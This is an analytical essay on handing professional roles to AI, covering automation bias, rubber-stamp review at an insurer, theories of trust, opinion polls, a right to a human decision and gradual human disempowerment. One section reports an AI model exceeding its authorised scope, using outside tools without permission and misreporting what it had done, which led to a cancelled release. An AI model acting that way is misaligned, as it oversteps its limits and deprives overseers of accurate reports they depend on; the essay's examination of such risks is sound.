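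Later trials have been more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on managing a patient's care rather than on diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions that summarises the trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 to collaborate with clinicians. It improved their diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, which suggests that good design can remove much of the problem that Goh and colleagues found. But clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

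### Following a wrong answer

Averages like these don't show what happens when the software is wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a common measure of automation bias, the number of cases in which someone gives the right answer alone and then abandons it after seeing a wrong one from the software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

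A real system would probably not make that many mistakes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experts can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a more realistic error rate, in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent. Only 32 readings became less accurate after pathologists saw the software's answer, and in 12 of these the pathologists had adopted its mistake.

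Software can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it. The woman's renewal carries a similar risk, because a doctor who sees no warning on the transcript may assume there is nothing to find.

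Training doesn't reliably protect physicians from an AI's errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained serious errors. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians either. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the software displayed a visual explanation.

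Some evidence suggests that doctors in ordinary practice keep their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that gathers information from patients before they see a specialist. A statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that the doctors who received it were not simply copying it. Physicians also follow bad advice from human experts, as Sánchez notes, so replacing the chatbot with a senior colleague would not remove the problem.

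### Approval in 1.2 seconds

In all of these studies, the reviewers at least looked at each case. In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, had refused payment for more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system compared the treatment with the patient's diagnosis and picked out claims that did not match the insurer's list. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

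At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each patient's file, they would have needed 10,000 hours. They were qualified to disagree and presumably had the power to, but they did not have the time, and according to the report they did not open the files.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive tests and treatments. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews came after treatment. That is a fair answer to the accusation that the system kept patients from being treated, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay still gets the bill. If matching two codes requires no medical judgement, the honest course is to tell patients that software made the decision, because a doctor's signature suggests that somebody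 considered their case.

California's SB 1120 could cover such a system whether or not it counts as AI. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* says the law appears to apply to reviews both before and after treatment. The law also requires the physician to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which would be hard for a physician who spends 1.2 seconds on a review. But it sets no minimum review time, and many employers' health plans fall outside state insurance law. Regulators will have to ask insurers for records of how long their doctors spend on each review and how often they disagree with the system.

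### Losing the skill to disagree

A competent reviewer may not stay competent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

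The fall is worrying because missed adenomas can become cancers, but the software may not have caused it. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the mix of patients who had procedures without AI may have changed once the software was available. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

Later research has not confirmed the loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in the field, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, counted procedures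 that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so a doctor who had become worse at spotting smaller growths could score just as well.

Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but present evidence does not establish that it happens. The risk may be greater for doctors who only approve renewals than for those who perform colonoscopies, who still have to examine the bowel themselves. A clinic could guard against loss of skill by having its doctors decide some cases before seeing the software's answer. This would also let the clinic measure directly how well they do without the software.

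### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks governments rely far too much on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two objections. First, people cannot do what the policies expect, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and seldom notice when a system has failed. Second, the promise of a human reviewer makes faulty systems seem acceptable, so governments adopt software they ought to reject, and the policies then protect agencies and software suppliers better than they protect the public.

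Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. In Utah, this would mean testing whether doctors catch dangerous renewals before counting their approval as a safeguard.

His first objection is well supported as a warning but too strong as a general rule. People improve on AI when they are better than it at the task, as they were at identifying birds, and even a reviewer who catches only half of the dangerous renewals may save lives. The second objection is harder to answer. A reviewer's signature costs a company very little, and it gives regulators a reason to permit a system they might otherwise refuse.

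#### What review can still do

Review may also deter misconduct, a benefit that an error rate doesn't measure. A manager who wants software to push unsuitable funds has to worry that a reviewer will notice and tell the regulator. This works only if the reviewer can see the pattern in the software's recommendations and doesn't depend on that manager for her job.

Human reviewers may also stop a rare disaster. If a faulty update made the software renew every request at ten times the usual dose, almost any doctor, even one who misses subtle mistakes, would notice within minutes. But to stop it, the doctor must recognise the warning and know she is allowed to act. Before Knight Capital's faulty program began trading in 2012, an internal system sent staff 97 emails referring to the error, and nobody acted on them.

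Appeals are probably the best use of human review. Someone who challenges a decision brings information that the software lacked, and the reviewer can spend an hour on her case because relatively few people appeal. But because so few do, appeals are a poor substitute for checking decisions beforehand. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal against its automated refusals. If software wrongly approves a drug for a patient, she has no reason to appeal until she becomes ill.

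Keeping humans involved also preserves their ability to work without the software when it fails or its supplier goes bankrupt. To keep that ability, they need regular practice at making the decisions themselves, and clicking "approve" gives them little of that practice.

### Approving everything, sampling or escalating

A company with a limited number of doctors must decide which cases they see. The doctors could approve every decision beforehand, check a random sample afterwards, or examine only the cases that the software or a fixed rule sends them, which is called escalation.

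Suppose the software again handles 10,000 renewals and gets 200 wrong. Doctors who must approve every renewal spend two minutes on each and catch half of the errors. With sampling or escalation, they spend ten minutes on each case they review. Assume that the escalated tenth of cases contains 60 per cent of the errors, and that the extra time lets doctors catch 80 per cent of those. In every design that lets doctors stop a renewal, they wrongly stop 2 per cent of the safe ones they review.

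| | Approve all beforehand | Sample 5 per cent afterwards | Escalate 10 per cent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that doctors see | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Doctors' time | 333 hours | 83 hours | 167 hours |
| Dangerous renewals stopped in time | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| Safe renewals wrongly stopped | 196 | 0 | 18 |
| Total errors | 296 | 200 | 122 |

Escalation works best here because the doctors review the cases where errors are concentrated. If the software chose cases at random, the escalated tenth would contain only 20 errors. The doctors would then catch 16 and wrongly stop about 20 safe renewals, leaving slightly more errors than with no review. Software is also least likely to escalate the mistakes it doesn't recognise. If it treats the woman's "bit of indigestion" as unimportant, it will not send her case to a doctor, but a fixed rule that every blood thinner renewal goes to a doctor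 would.

Reviewing a sample of past decisions comes too late to prevent the errors in it, but it can reveal faults that nobody would notice one case at a time. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false, which a doctor at one bedside could not have worked out. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those the software classified as safe, would also show whether the escalation rule was working.

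Breast screening shows that a carefully designed division of work can succeed. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the riskiest, whereas in standard screening two read every image. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports using fewer human readers but not removing them.

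The pension fund could escalate its riskiest trades and sample the rest. A board may vote on only one merger in ten years, so it cannot use sampling. Instead, each human director could write down how they would vote, and why, before reading the AI system's opinion. If all eight then changed their minds to agree with it, the chair would have good reason to postpone the vote and ask what had persuaded them.

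## Trust and reliance

If a chair postpones a merger vote because all eight directors have changed their minds to match an AI system, the chair probably fears that they trust it too much. Many philosophers would say that the directors can rely on the system but can't trust it. The distinction affects what a patient or a saver loses when software replaces a professional.

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Only someone we trust can betray us. Immanuel Kant, for example, had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on any concern for them.

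We can also keep relying on people after we stop trusting them. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may still buy there, because they expect the shopkeeper to protect his profits and the new security guards to deter poisoners.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person we trust. A pension saver can trust a swindler or distrust an honest adviser. An opinion poll can therefore measure how many people trust an AI system, but not whether the system is trustworthy.

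### Why software may not deserve the word

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists five features of trust. When we trust someone to do something, we are confident that she will do it, we think she is competent to do it, and we are vulnerable if she doesn't. She could also betray us, and we expect her to act out of goodwill or because she ought to. Ryan accepts that an AI system can meet the first three conditions, but he thinks it fails the other two because it has no feelings towards us and nobody can hold it responsible. Some theories of trust require only the first three conditions, but Ryan thinks these theories describe reliance rather than trust.

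Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes a similar argument about doctors. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again but doesn't trust her. A man in chronic pain does trust the family doctor who has treated him for 15 years. She wants to help him and would deserve blame if she neglected him. When software misses a diagnosis, we blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor rather than the software.

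Hatherley expects the problem to grow as the software improves. If the software becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust, even if they still discuss the results with a human.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that trust requires goodwill. We seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises an alternative from the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who think being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill can make someone more trustworthy, but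 they do not require it.

*Trustworthy AI* (2024) adds that people routinely talk about trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, all these people are mistaken. I think this objection is weak, because people also say that the office printer hates them, and a theory of hatred doesn't have to account for that usage.

Goodwill matters most when something happens that nobody planned for. A doctor who cared about the 71-year-old woman on blood thinners might notice that she looked pale, or ring her on a Friday evening because a test result seemed odd. Software that had passed every test might do nothing in the same situation. It might also respond sensibly, as language models often do in situations nobody tested, but the woman would have less reason to expect that from the software than from the doctor.

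Goodwill is not enough to make someone trustworthy, however. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He means well, but he acts in an untrustworthy way, because the parents put him in charge only of their child. When we trust someone, we usually give them some discretion within limits. Engineers can test whether an AI system keeps to such limits without first deciding whether it has goodwill.

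### Trusting the people behind the software

Hatherley deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, although most patients will encounter medical AI through an institution such as a clinic. A clinic can make promises, employ people who care about keeping them, and betray its patients. The woman could rely on the renewal software as she relies on a blood-testing machine, and trust the clinic to choose the software carefully and tell her if it goes wrong.

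Another reply is that well-founded reliance is enough, since nobody needs an autopilot to wish the passengers well. But the passengers haven't read the test results. They rely on the autopilot because they trust engineers and inspectors to have done their jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more we monitor someone, the less we trust her. Monitoring can replace trust in the software, but the woman can't do the monitoring herself, so she has to trust whoever does it.

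The patient probably has the most to lose of the three groups that depend on the imaginary system. Hatherley cites research suggesting that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and follow treatment. If she hides her drinking from the software, renewing her prescription becomes more dangerous. But some people may find software easier to talk to. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person was.

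Even if the software gets every fact it needs, the woman may want somebody to care whether she recovers. She might happily do without that for a routine renewal, but not when she learns she has cancer.

A retired teacher loses much less when software buys her pension fund's bonds, because she never had a relationship with the employee who used to buy them. She trusts the trustees to choose a good firm and to dismiss a bad one. The firm they choose can still betray her, even when its software works as intended. Charles Schwab's automated adviser, for example, kept clients' money in cash for the company's benefit.

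Shareholders are somewhere in between. They get audited accounts and can vote directors out, so the law doesn't make them rely on trust alone. But directors also deal with things no contract provided for, such as a secret takeover offer, and shareholders can't watch them do it. Shareholders still have eight people to trust if one director in nine is an AI system, but if eight are, they have to trust whoever chose and configured the systems, who could easily be the managers the board is supposed to supervise.

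### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Psychologists have tested whether people rely on software when they should. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments in 2015. In one, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own later predictions or on a statistical model's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's predictions chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen them did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

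People are more willing to use a model when they have even a little control over its predictions. In a follow-up experiment on predicting pupils' test scores, fewer than half the participants chose a model whose predictions they could not change, but about 70 per cent chose it when they could adjust each prediction by two points. Offering some control could therefore encourage people to use good software, but a nearly useless override could also make a bad system acceptable to them.

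In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice and let them revise their guesses. People moved an average of 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they attributed it to other people. In forecasting world events, national security professionals paid less attention to the algorithm than amateurs did and were less accurate as a result.

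Dietvorst's and Logg's results conflict less than they seem to. Most of Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model until they saw it make mistakes, and Logg's participants saw no mistakes. People may start with high expectations of software, then lose more confidence in it than in themselves after mistakes.

Medicine seems to be different, because many people avoid the software from the start. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered more than 200 business students a free stress test and told them that the provider, either a doctor or a computer, had been right in 82 to 85 per cent of previous cases. Forty per cent of those offered the doctor signed up, compared with about 27 per cent of those offered the computer. The researchers argue that people consider their own case unusual and expect a computer to treat them like everyone else. In another experiment,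 the resistance disappeared when the software advised a doctor who made the decision.

#### Experiments since chatbots became common

Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and concluded that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel the task needs personal attention. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. This pattern fits most of the findings above. If the conclusion is right, a teacher may accept software that trades her fund's bonds and still refuse to let it decide when she can afford to retire.

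Professionals who use AI can also lose other people's trust. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors that differed only in whether and how the doctor used AI. People rated the doctors who used it as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even if they used it only for paperwork. The differences were small, and nobody was choosing a real doctor. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI lost trust, but those exposed by somebody else lost more. Doctors and fund managers therefore have some incentive to hide their use of AI, although patients and savers need to know about it.

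People react differently when they don't know an answer came from AI. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from a language model. The participants could barely tell the two apart, and rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors'. They rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' and were often willing to follow the inaccurate advice. The study used an older model, but newer models write more fluently, so their mistakes may be just as hard to notice.

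Experience with a real system may make people more willing to use it. In the 2026 trial of Google's AMIE at an American clinic, the 100 patients had a better opinion of AI after talking to the system. However, they had agreed to take part, and doctors were watching the conversations.

None of this shows how much people should rely on AI. People respond to a label, a visible mistake or a confident answer, and each is a poor predictor of whether the software will make a dangerous error.

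### What surveys ask

People's survey answers depend heavily on the job they imagine the AI doing. In April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,653 American adults. Sixty-three per cent considered AI-generated health information somewhat or very reliable, but 49 per cent were uncomfortable with health professionals using AI tools, rather than experience alone, to make decisions about their care. Someone can consistently be happy to look up a rash with AI and not want it involved in her treatment. Neither question covered an AI system treating patients without a doctor.

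The evidence on whether people trust AI with their money comes largely from companies with products to sell. In 2025 the online broker eToro surveyed 11,000 private investors. About half said they would use a tool such as ChatGPT to choose or change their investments, and 13 per cent said they already did. Using a tool this way could mean asking it to explain a fund or buying whatever it recommends. The respondents also pick their own investments, so they may be bolder than people who have never chosen a share.

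Executives sound even more enthusiastic. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74 per cent of executives had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends. Most people's friends know very little about their company's business, so preferring AI's advice to theirs is weak evidence of trust in AI.

#### The origin of the 94 per cent claim

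Dataiku (2025), a company that sells AI software to businesses, reports that 94 per cent of 504 chief executives think AI gives better advice than one of their directors. The Harris Poll interviewed them online for Dataiku between 25 January and 7 February 2025. There were 201 in the United States, and the rest were in Britain, France and Germany. They all ran companies with more than 500 employees and annual revenue above $500 million, £250 million or €250 million.

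According to Dataiku's press release, 94 per cent of respondents, or about 474, said an AI agent "could provide equal or better counsel" on business matters than "a human board member". The popular version, that 94 per cent thought the AI's advice would be better, is wrong because the figure also covers those who thought it would be equally good. The published result would be the same if 400 respondents thought the advice would be equally good and only 74 thought it would be better.

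The rest of the wording also favours AI. "Could" allows for software that does not exist yet, and "a human board member" may have made respondents think of their least useful director. Chief executives are not neutral judges of directors, since the board can dismiss them. The poll is no evidence that 94 per cent of them wanted AI to replace a director, let alone that shareholders would agree.

The same poll's other famous figure shows how such claims get stronger when they are quoted. According to the press release, 89 per cent believed AI could develop an "equal or better" strategic plan than one or more of their senior executives. Fortune (2025) quotes the survey report as saying only "better", though the magazine reported the directors' figure correctly, as "equal or greater counsel".

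A year later, chief executives seemed more cautious. Harris polled 900 of them in eight countries for Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). Eighty per cent said they questioned or challenged AI's output, and 51 per cent still required human approval for critical decisions. Confidence in deploying AI agents at scale had fallen from 41 to 31 per cent, although adding four countries to the poll may explain some of the drop. An executive who challenges AI's output does not necessarily distrust it, and may be questioning it as a good director questions a report from the finance chief.

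### What would justify relying on a system

The best evidence that a system works is a long record on the same task, with the same kinds of people, including what happened to them afterwards. Polls aren't evidence that it works, and Doctronic's study of urgent care and a short trading contest both fall far short of such a record.

Someone independent should also test the system, because its maker decides which tests to run and which results to publish. An outside tester can look for situations the maker did not think of, including ones in which the system can finish its task only by breaking a rule. The tester also needs to report how many cases were tested. If a system breaks its limits in none of *n* test cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 per cent for 300 cases. The system that manages the teachers' fund makes 600 trades a day,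 so it could pass all 300 realistic cases and still make up to six forbidden trades a day.

This evidence can stop being valid when the supplier updates the model. Suppose a clinic keeps a file of 200 renewal requests that the software should refuse. The new version might catch eight that the old one missed but miss six that the old one caught, raising the total from 190 to 192. If those six are all people with ulcers who take blood thinners, the update is an improvement for most patients but a danger to the 71-year-old woman. The clinic has to compare the two versions case by case and keep using the old one until it has finished.

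#### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI had a similar problem with one of its main products. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows what people want. One test checked whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, whereas GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

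The result was impressive, but OpenAI had designed the test itself. Six days after the launch, it updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model was better at completing long tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two ways. It sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had or had not done.

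Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and anyone who delegates a professional role to software faces it too. If the first trade made by the system managing the teachers' fund fails, we want it to look for another way to reduce risk, but not to get around the 2 per cent limit on a single company by buying a derivative that the mandate's drafters overlooked. Similarly, software that cannot find the woman's blood test should ask her for it rather than try to log in to her hospital's computer, even if, like Baier's babysitter, it might be trying to help.

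The dishonesty may be even more serious, because it weakens human review, the usual protection against overreach. A doctor who reviews prescription renewals, or a committee that reads a weekly list of trades, often depends on the system's own account of what it did. If that account may be false, the clinic or investment firm needs records from the pharmacy or broker that the system can't edit.

We should be careful about what we infer from one cancelled release. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model, not a licensed prescriber or fund manager, and a firm could give such a model far fewer tools. The decision also counts in favour of trusting institutions, since OpenAI found the fault before public release and cancelled the launch. But its customers could not have checked for it themselves, and a company with less money or a more impatient chief executive might have released the model anyway.

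OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work, including building financial models. An investment firm that had spent the autumn testing GPT-6 Astra would have had to repeat its tests before switching.

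## Whether professional office should be reserved for humans

Even if an AI system passed every test that a clinic, an investment firm and a board could devise, and passed them again after each update, many people would still want their doctor, fund manager and company directors to be human, for reasons that have little to do with error rates. They may think that anyone who decides for others should have to live under the same kinds of decision themselves, or that people have a right to a human decision about their own lives. They may also fear that if society delegates one post after another, each for a sensible reason, humans will end up with very little influence.

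### Facing the same decisions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should be exposed to such decisions themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be a defendant, so a verdict is something that citizens impose on each other. Software cannot stand trial, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

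This argument does not depend on humans judging more accurately than machines, so a more accurate machine would not refute it. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that facing the same risks makes people merciful, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that exchangeable roles are a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, a human judge may go easy on people of her own class, and the thought that she could be tried herself may restrain her. If software has no class interest, it may not need that restraint. The people who profit from the software still need it, but the law could make them share the risk. It could require executives of a company that renews prescriptions to use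 the software for their own medicines, and partners in an investment firm to keep their pensions in the same portfolio as the teachers'.

Human professionals often fail this standard. A doctor of 30 may not need a blood thinner for another 40 years, and a male obstetrician will never give birth. Patients can also change doctors, and trustees can dismiss an investment firm, whereas a defendant cannot choose another jury. The argument is therefore strongest for professional decisions that resemble a verdict, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation or a hospital panel's choice of who gets the only available liver. It gives the 71-year-old woman little reason to insist that a human renew her prescription.

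### The claim to a human decision

EU data protection law already gives people a limited right to avoid fully automated decisions, and American courts have moved towards one. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a computer's risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considered whether such a right could be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the objection that machines do not treat each case individually, or wider harm to society. He concluded that none of these supports a general right.

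Machines are often more accurate than people. Huq cites a study of defendants in domestic violence cases, which estimated that using a model to decide whom to release could cut the share who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. Flint, Michigan, had a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the humans who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

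Huq doubts that a human decision shows people more respect, though many feel that it does. He argues that an official with a long queue may hurry through a case or take a dislike to the applicant, and that having a stranger examine one's failings can be humiliating. Some people would rather tell a machine that they have fallen behind with the rent. Huq also rejects the argument that the hope of mercy gives people a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

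That last point is a good answer to someone who claims a right, but a weaker one to Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who want institutions to allow for mercy whether or not anyone has a right to it. Suppose the woman has missed the blood test she needs for a renewal because her husband was dying. A kind doctor might call the laboratory and arrange a test for that afternoon. Software could do the same if its designers allowed it, but they would have to decide in advance how much discretion it had.

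Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. In 2020 this was a strong argument for involving a human, because most decision software could not process an explanation. Today's language models can, but an applicant still needs a person or system with the power to correct the record.

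Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so about 2 per cent of the patients it gives a 2 per cent risk of bleeding do bleed. Huq's right would also cover privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up the idea and suggests that the public may one day demand decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher about the European version of that right. He thinks it has failed to make decisions accurate or to protect dignity, and he wants the law to find other ways to support human agency.

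In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the usual premise of arguments for machine decisions, that human decisions are so bad that a machine's must be better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that human failings don't show how well the software performs. But a loan officer may ignore those considerations too, so Solove and Matsumi explain what a good decision requires without showing that a human will provide it.

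Huq's argument is also limited to decisions that governments make in large numbers, with plenty of past cases to learn from. It could extend to prescription renewals, which are similar, but not to a merger that a board considers once in ten years, because nobody has the data to check whether the software's estimate of a 70 per cent chance of success is accurate. Since neither people nor software has a proven record on such rare decisions, one cannot reject a demand for human judgement on the grounds that software performs better.

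Even if patients have a right to a human decision, that does not mean only humans should hold the office, because people can usually waive their rights. A clinic could provide a doctor for patients who asked for one, and the others could keep the cheap renewals they would lose if the work were reserved for doctors.

### When every delegation makes sense

A patient who waives her right to a doctor considers only her own case, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when everyone makes that choice. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can get better treatment by threatening to withdraw. If AI supplies most of the labour and judgement, that threat loses its force.

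Competition could cause humans to lose influence without any AI system rebelling. A firm that keeps employing expensive humans loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that protects them may fall behind its rivals. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies that depend on AI can use their profits to lobby for laws that favour it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, in which humans permanently lose control of their future.

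The retired teachers could see a small version of this. Suppose the manufacturing company plans to close the factory in their town. Their fund owns shares in the company, but software votes them because it reads the papers more carefully than the old manager did. Software also sits on the board, where it gives better advice than the director it replaced. Each change raised the fund's returns a little. Teachers who object to the closure can now write to only one human, a trustee who receives a monthly report and has never discussed the factory with anyone.

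*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. That is a large assumption. Utah's medical board objected to AI renewals within months, and a few widely reported deaths would probably have halted the programme. But people react most strongly to sudden harm, and they may never protest a slow loss of influence.

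A more serious objection to reserving professional office for humans is that holding a title does not guarantee influence. Eight human directors who always copy the software's opinion have given up their power while keeping their seats. A single trustee who writes the fund's voting policy, and can change it at any time, may have a great deal of power without casting any votes. If the aim is to preserve human influence, it matters more who sets the goals, who owns the assets and who can reverse a decision than whether a human holds each post.

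Still, a law that reserves offices for humans is easy to enforce, because a court can check in a minute whether a director is human but may need months to find out whether she thinks for herself. The law also binds every firm at once, so none loses business by complying. Chesterman (2026) extends the concern about control to legal personhood. He suggests that if superintelligence ever arrives, whether machines should be legal persons may depend less on how intelligent they are than on whether humans can keep their own institutions in charge.

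### Roman slaves and their owners' debts

Slaves did a great deal of skilled work in ancient Rome. They ran shops, banks and ships, and some practised medicine. The law treated them as property without legal personality, so they could not own anything, sue or be sued, but a merchant who sold wool to a slave could often sue the owner.

How much the merchant recovered depended on the authority the owner had given the slave. Many slaves managed a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods that legally still belonged to the owner. *The roman peculium and the origin of limited liability in Roman law* discusses the claim against this fund as one of a group of related legal actions that made owners liable for other people's contracts. The table also includes the separate rule for wrongs such as theft.

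| Roman action | When it applied | What the owner owed | A rough modern parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* | The owner had authorised the deal | The whole debt | A manager approves a trade that software proposed |
| *Institoria* | The owner had put the slave in charge of a business, and the debt arose from it | The whole debt | A clinic puts software in charge of renewals |
| *De peculio* | The slave had a fund but no such authority | Up to the value of the fund, plus anything the owner had gained from the deal | A firm gives a trading agent a fixed sum and promises no more |
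| *Tributoria* | The owner knew the slave was trading with the fund | A fair share-out of the trading stock among the creditors, including the owner | A bankrupt agent's operator gets no priority over its suppliers |
| Noxal action | The slave had stolen or caused damage | Compensation, or surrender of the slave | An operator pays for the harm or hands over the software |

Suppose a slave ran a shop with stock worth 10,000 sesterces, and owed 12,000 to a wool merchant and 3,000 to his owner. If the owner had appointed him to run the shop, the merchant could claim all 12,000. If the merchant could claim only against the slave's fund, the owner deducted his own 3,000 first, leaving the merchant 7,000. If the owner had known about the trading, the two shared the stock in proportion to their debts, so the merchant got 8,000 and the owner 2,000.

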